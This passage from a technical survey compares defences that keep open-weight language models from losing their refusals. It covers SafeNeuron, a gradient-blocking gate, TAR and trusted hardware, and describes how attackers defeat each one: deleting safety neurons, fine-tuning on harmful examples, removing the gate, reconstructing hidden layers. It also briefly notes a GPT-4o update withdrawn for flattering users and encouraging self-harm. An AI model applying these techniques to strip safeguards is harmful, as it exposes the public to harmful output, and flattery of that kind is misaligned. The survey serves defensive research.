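Deleting knowledge from a model does not protect its refusals. As described earlier, Wei and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by deleting 2.4% of its weights. *SafeNeuron* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by freezing the neurons that the model already uses for safety and training the others to refuse as well. The aim is for the defender to benefit from the same redundancy that lets training get round a freeze.

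The method finds safety neurons by running the model on harmful and harmless prompts and recording each neuron's activation. It scores each neuron by taking the difference between its average activations on the two sets and dividing by its standard deviation. A neuron that averages 0.9 on harmful prompts and 0.3 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15, scores 4. The method selects neurons that score above 3 on Qwen models and above 2 on Llama models, as well as any neuron whose activation rises unusually sharply on harmful prompts compared with others in its layer. The harmless prompts were general reasoning questions, so some selected neurons may respond to a difference in style or subject rather than to harm.

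They then freeze these neurons and train the rest with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. About 30% of the pairs concern safety and the others are general.

Freezing the safety neurons might not achieve much by itself. The model can already use them to refuse, so training would put little pressure on the other neurons to learn the same thing. The detailed algorithm deals with this by also setting the frozen neurons' outputs to zero during training. The model then has to learn to refuse without them, much as SGTM teaches a model to manage without its designated weights. When the developer switches the neurons back on, the model should have both the old and the new pathways.

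To test the result, the researchers deleted the safety neurons, gave the models 313 harmful prompts, and used Llama-Guard to classify each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the share of harmful answers after deletion.

| Model | Original | Ordinary DPO | SafeNeuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 78% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 81% | 18% |
| Llama 3B | 56% | 7% | 6% |
| Llama 8B | 71% | 45% | 17% |
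| Gemma-7B | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

SafeNeuron helped a great deal on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 8B but was barely better than ordinary DPO on Llama 3B and Gemma. Further rounds of finding, freezing and training lowered the figure for Qwen2.5-7B from 58% to 50%. One round of SafeNeuron also lowered that model's accuracy on school maths problems from 73.6% to 71.0%, whereas ordinary DPO raised it to 78.0%. A real attacker would search the released model for its current safety neurons, so a demanding test has to delete those and not just the ones found before training.

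None of the tests involved hostile fine-tuning, so the results apply to an attacker who deletes neurons and are weak evidence about one who trains the model on harmful examples. A simple example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above 1, and the score comes from one pathway with a weight of 2. Deleting that pathway ends the refusals. If a second pathway also has a weight of 2, the score starts at 4, and the model still refuses after losing either one. But an attacker who trains the model lowers both weights at once. If each step reduces every weight by 0.1, the score falls to 1 after 10 steps with one pathway and after 15 with two. The second pathway therefore fully protects against a single deletion but makes the attacker train only 50% longer.

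A real model is more complicated, and training might also override both pathways in a later layer. It would be easy to test the protection directly by fine-tuning SafeNeuron and ordinary DPO models on the same 5, 25 and 100 harmful examples and comparing their refusal rates.

### What each method leaves for an attacker to undo

| Method | What the released weights still contain | What the attacker needs | Likely easiest attack |
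|---|---|---|---|
| Private Mask Pre-Training | All the model's knowledge and skills | Data for the new task, and perhaps the mask or more pre-training | Fine-tune anyway and accept a weaker result |
| SGTM | Little knowledge of the deleted topic | A large amount of text on that topic | Train on the text, or put the information in the prompt |
| SafeNeuron | All the harmful knowledge, with extra pathways for refusing | Harmful examples with compliant answers | Ordinary harmful fine-tuning |

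SGTM offers the strongest protection of the three for a model that anyone can download, because the attacker has to supply information that the model file lacks. With SafeNeuron, the attacker only has to change whether the model uses information it already contains. Private Mask Pre-Training also leaves that information in place, and has added only a modest obstacle in tests so far. Other researchers try to make released weights resist training without using a mask.

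Deletion works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to culture a particular virus. Producing a fraudulent email or a harassing message takes little more than ordinary writing ability, which no developer could delete without making the language model useless. For those harms, an open-weight model has to rely on refusals. Neither SGTM nor Private Mask Pre-Training was designed to preserve refusals, and SafeNeuron has not yet defended them against fine-tuning.

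## What could enforce a freeze after release?

With all the methods in the last two sections, an attacker has the complete weights and can train them with any program. A developer can limit this by withholding all or part of the model, which makes it less open. Otherwise, the resistance has to come from the released weights themselves.

### Keeping the weights and the mask

Hosted fine-tuning enforces a mask completely, and the attacker can choose only the data and perhaps a few settings. The data alone can still defeat the freeze, as Lee and colleagues found using a hundred harmful examples.

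Control over training is more valuable for the other defences it allows than for enforcing a freeze. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that some defences act during fine-tuning, for instance by adding safety data, and others repair the model afterwards. Both require a provider that controls the process. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

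In exchange, users have to send their data to the provider, and they can't study the weights or run the model offline. They also have to trust that the provider trained the model as agreed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to check this. The provider saves the model's state at the edges of blocks of computation, each of which might cover four layers and three training steps. It sends the customer a hash of each state, a short fingerprint that changes if the state does. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read, can later recompute a block and compare the result. If the agreed procedure included a mask, this check could expose a provider that left it out.

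### Keeping part of the model back

A developer could instead release most of a model and keep the frozen layers on its own server. The user's machine would run the released layers and exchange activations with the server for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would include 50 seconds of waiting. Casper and colleagues regard this delay as a fundamental limitation. They also note that this kind of release isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model on their own.

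An attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers from their inputs and outputs. For a single matrix with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 independent input–output pairs are enough to solve for every entry, if the outputs are exact. Whole layers are harder because they are not linear. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, but that researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty grows with model size or the share hidden.

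Hiding some layers, even perfectly, doesn't stop an attacker from training the others. If the server keeps the lower half of the model, the attacker receives its output and can train the upper half. Training the upper half was enough to remove refusals in the hundred-example attacks. Keeping the upper half on the server looks more promising, because the attacker then needs gradients from the hidden layers to train the released ones, and the server can withhold them. The attacker would have to estimate the gradients by making small changes and comparing the outputs, which would take many more queries. This advantage over a plain mask is an inference, and testing it would require measuring how many queries the attack takes.

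### Trusted hardware and encryption

The hidden layers can also run on the user's own machine, inside a TEE. Running a whole model there gives the best protection but can be slow. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that CPUs multiply matrices much more slowly than GPUs, and moving data in and out of protected memory takes extra time.

Memory speed also limits how fast a model can run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, and the processor must read nearly all of it for each token. Memory that delivers 300 GB per second allows about two tokens per second for a single user, compared with about 21 at 3,000 GB per second. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, concludes that models of this size need GPUs with their own TEEs, which cost more and lose some time encrypting data sent to and from the CPU.

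As a compromise, many designs keep only sensitive computations in the TEE and have an ordinary GPU do the heavy multiplication with disguised weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes one such system, Soter, in which the TEE multiplies the weights by a secret number. Suppose a row has weights 1 and 2, the secret number is 7 and the input is (3, 4). The GPU receives the weights as 7 and 14 and computes 77. The TEE divides this by 7 to get the correct output, 11. The GPU's owner never sees the true weights but can tell that the second is twice the first.

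Newer schemes use more elaborate disguises, but these can leak too. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports breaking one of them, ArrowCloak, by exploiting regularities left in the disguised weights. *TZ-LLM* (2025) objects more generally that any partition leaves some of the weights outside the TEE. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of the model and keeps the keys in trusted hardware, but it does not consider attackers who obtain the keys or exploit physical side channels, such as a chip's power use.

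A scheme's security can be hard to judge when its developers have not defined what it should prevent. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, propose three definitions. The weakest requires that no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of recovering the original weights from the released version. The researchers tested TaylorMLP, a scheme for releasing a transformed model that gives the same answers but runs up to eight times slower, and extracted the original weights. None of the three definitions requires a model to resist harmful fine-tuning.

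Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, has a firmer mathematical basis. Casper and colleagues describe a possible release in which the developer publishes an encrypted model but only the developer can encrypt inputs for it, so every use would still go through the developer's service. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but an 8-billion-weight model is at least 80 times larger. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that TEEs are currently the only pragmatic way to protect a language model while it is running.

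Most of this work is designed to prevent copying, but a freeze has to prevent changes to the model's behaviour. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) comes closer by controlling who can adapt a model. It keeps a small set of "key" weights in a TEE, and authorised users fine-tune only those. Without the key weights, the model's accuracy drops almost to chance. But an authorised user can still teach the model something harmful, and the method has not yet been extended to large language models.

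### A gate that blocks harmful updates

*Gradient Immunity* proposes a fixed component that stops harmful examples from training a model but still lets harmless ones train it. The component sits after the last Transformer layer, where the model has turned each token into a vector h (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). In the backward pass, gradients have to go through this point to reach the layers below. The researchers build the component in five steps.

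1. Run the model on harmful examples and collect the vectors h.
2. Find the directions perpendicular to all of these vectors, known as their common null space, and use them as the columns of a matrix V. This makes hV zero for every collected vector.
3. Compute W = VVᵀ, which makes hW zero for the same vectors.
4. Insert a "cubic layer" that replaces h with (hWhᵀ)h. The bracket is a single number, so the layer changes the length of h but not its direction. The gradient through this layer is a sum of three terms, each containing hW or hWᵀ, so it is zero for the collected vectors.
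5. Add an "inverse adapter" that restores the original length, so the model's answers stay the same.

For example, suppose h has only two entries and the harmful vector is (0.6, 0.8). The perpendicular direction is (−0.8, 0.6), so

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

The harmful vector times W is (0, 0). For a harmless vector (1, 0), the bracket is 0.64. The cubic layer outputs (0.64, 0), and the adapter divides by 0.64 to recover (1, 0). For the harmful vector the bracket is 0, so the adapter would have to divide zero by zero.

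The exact construction also runs out of room. As the researchers add harmful examples, the vectors soon point in every available direction and none is perpendicular to all of them. This happened after between 13 and 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. They therefore use the directions in which the harmful vectors are smallest, and apply a threshold τ:

$$\text{set the gradient to zero if}\quad \frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}\le\tau$$

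In the two-entry example, this ratio is 0 for the harmful vector and 0.8 for the harmless one. The new vector (0.7, 0.7), which is close to the harmful one, has a ratio of 0.14, so a threshold of 0.2 would block it too.

The cubic layer and the adapter together return h unchanged, so by the chain rule they also leave the gradient unchanged wherever the adapter is defined. The threshold rule therefore has to block the update, through a command in the training software that sets the gradient to zero, much like an ordinary mask.

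The researchers tested the gate by fine-tuning the last five layers of two models on harmful examples. The last column gives the share of harmless examples that the gate let through.

| Model and harmful dataset | Attack success before | After, no protection | After, with the gate | Harmless examples let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmfulBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
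| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmfulBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

These results look perfect because the developer already had the attacker's data. On JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench, the researchers built the gate from the same hundred examples they used for the attack. They also set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example they had. All five trainable layers come before the gate, so the harmful examples could hardly have changed the model.

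New harmful examples also tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones, so the gate should catch some data that the developer has never seen. But *Gradient Immunity* identifies examples that escape the gate as its main weakness, since they gradually change the vectors the gate relies on. The gate can also fail at high learning rates. The researchers kept the threshold fixed and trained Qwen3-14B further on data unlike the data they had used to set the threshold. The gate still blocked all the harmful examples at a learning rate of 0.00001, but it ended up blocking none at 0.0003.

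### What the gate's threat model leaves out

*Gradient Immunity* excludes "attacks that require deleting, bypassing, replacing, or independently retraining the protected component". For a model that anyone can download, this excludes most of the problem, because attackers who have the file can do all four.

This exclusion is especially large for the gate. Deleting safety weights usually reduces a model's general ability, but this gate has almost no effect on the model's output. On 500 harmless test samples, the model with the inverse adapter had the same most likely next token as the original model. An attacker who removed the gate would therefore get the original model back without having to repair it. Putting the gate in a TEE wouldn't help much if the attacker could skip it.

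*Gradient Immunity* suggests fusing the gate with the rest of the model to make it harder to remove. A single new block would be trained to reproduce the combined output of the inverse adapter and the Transformer layer that follows it, so deleting the gate would also disrupt that layer's work. The paper reports only a preliminary check, in which the fused block does not yet fully reproduce the original behaviour. In the main experiments, the gate comes after the last Transformer layer, so there is no following layer to fuse it with.

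The remaining attacker has to leave the gate in place but can choose the data, the optimiser and the learning rate, much like a customer on Tinker. The gate might be useful to such a service, which could enforce it and cap the learning rate.

### Training the weights to resist training

Some developers try to make the released weights themselves hard to fine-tune, without a mask or a protected component. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. At each step, the developer simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run and measures how much the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still prefer refusals after such an attack. In symbols,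 TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{refusal}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average loss on refusals after the simulated attacks. The second keeps the unattacked model close to its original behaviour on harmless text, and λ balances the two.

In the two-weight network from earlier, y = b · a · x, rescaling the weights could let an attacker speed up training or a developer slow it down. If a is frozen at 1 and b starts at 6, the output is still 6, but each step removes only 5% of the remaining error instead of 20%. After ten steps, about 60% of the error remains instead of 11%. TAR searches for starting values that are hard to train in this sense, but only against the kinds of attack it simulates.

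Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest independent test. They tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, with 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. From these, they picked the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, where a high score means the answers are compliant, specific and convincing.

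Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 without extra protection, and the TAR version scored 0.12 lower. TAR also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. About 8 points of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, the average score over the malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not fall on two other models.

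Like freezing, TAR worked better against a weak attack. With at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, TAR with tuned settings reduced the harmfulness score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against full-strength fine-tuning, no setting of TAR or Booster, another defence, brought the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences in outside tests have lasted only several hundred steps. The researchers add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

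An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues used two simple attacks that involve no training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TAR, the more effective one raised attack success on AdvBench from 4% to 62%. The unprotected model reached 97%, so TAR provided some resistance, but the harmful knowledge was still in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a similar weakness in unlearning, where fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

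Removing the knowledge is a stronger defence, but it may slow attackers less than it seems. Rosati and colleagues compared a 6.9-billion-weight model trained on unfiltered text with a version that had never seen text a strict filter judged dangerous. After 293 updates on questions about hazardous biology, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Rescaling some of the filtered model's weights beforehand, which didn't change its answers, raised its result to 69.3%. On new questions, rescaling reduced the gap from about 15 points to 6, so much of the filtered model's apparent resistance came from the scale of its weights. The same check would be worth running on SGTM.

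More recent methods are designed to reduce the computation needed for TAR's simulated attacks. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026) replace these attacks with a second network that learns to produce harmful adapters while the model learns to resist them. They report up to 27.4% more robustness than competing methods and less than a 0.5% loss in general ability. Hossain and colleagues did not test AntiDote, and it needs an independent test given how earlier claims have fared.

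### What an attacker must control

| Method | What users give up | What an attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning with a mask | Access to the weights, privacy and offline use | The training data |
| Frozen layers on a server | Offline use and some speed | Training of the released layers, or enough queries to reconstruct the hidden ones |
| Frozen layers in a TEE | The choice of hardware, and often speed | Training of the released layers, or a flaw in the hardware or disguise |
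| Homomorphic encryption | Offline use and most of the speed | The developer's keys, or its encryption service |
| *Gradient Immunity* | Some harmless training | The model file; if the gate stays in place, the data and learning rate |
| TAR | Some general ability | The model file and a few hundred training steps |

An honest customer doesn't need any of these, because a recommended mask works as long as they keep it on. Against a hostile customer, hosting enforces the mask, but the customer can still attack through the training data, so the provider also needs to filter that data and test the finished model. The provider could also start from a model trained with TAR, since that doesn't interfere with the other defences.

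TAR is the only method in the table that still offers any resistance once someone has the complete file and ordinary hardware, and a few hundred training steps can defeat it. Partial release instead keeps people from getting all the weights. Its protection lasts until someone reconstructs, steals or learns to work around the hidden part.
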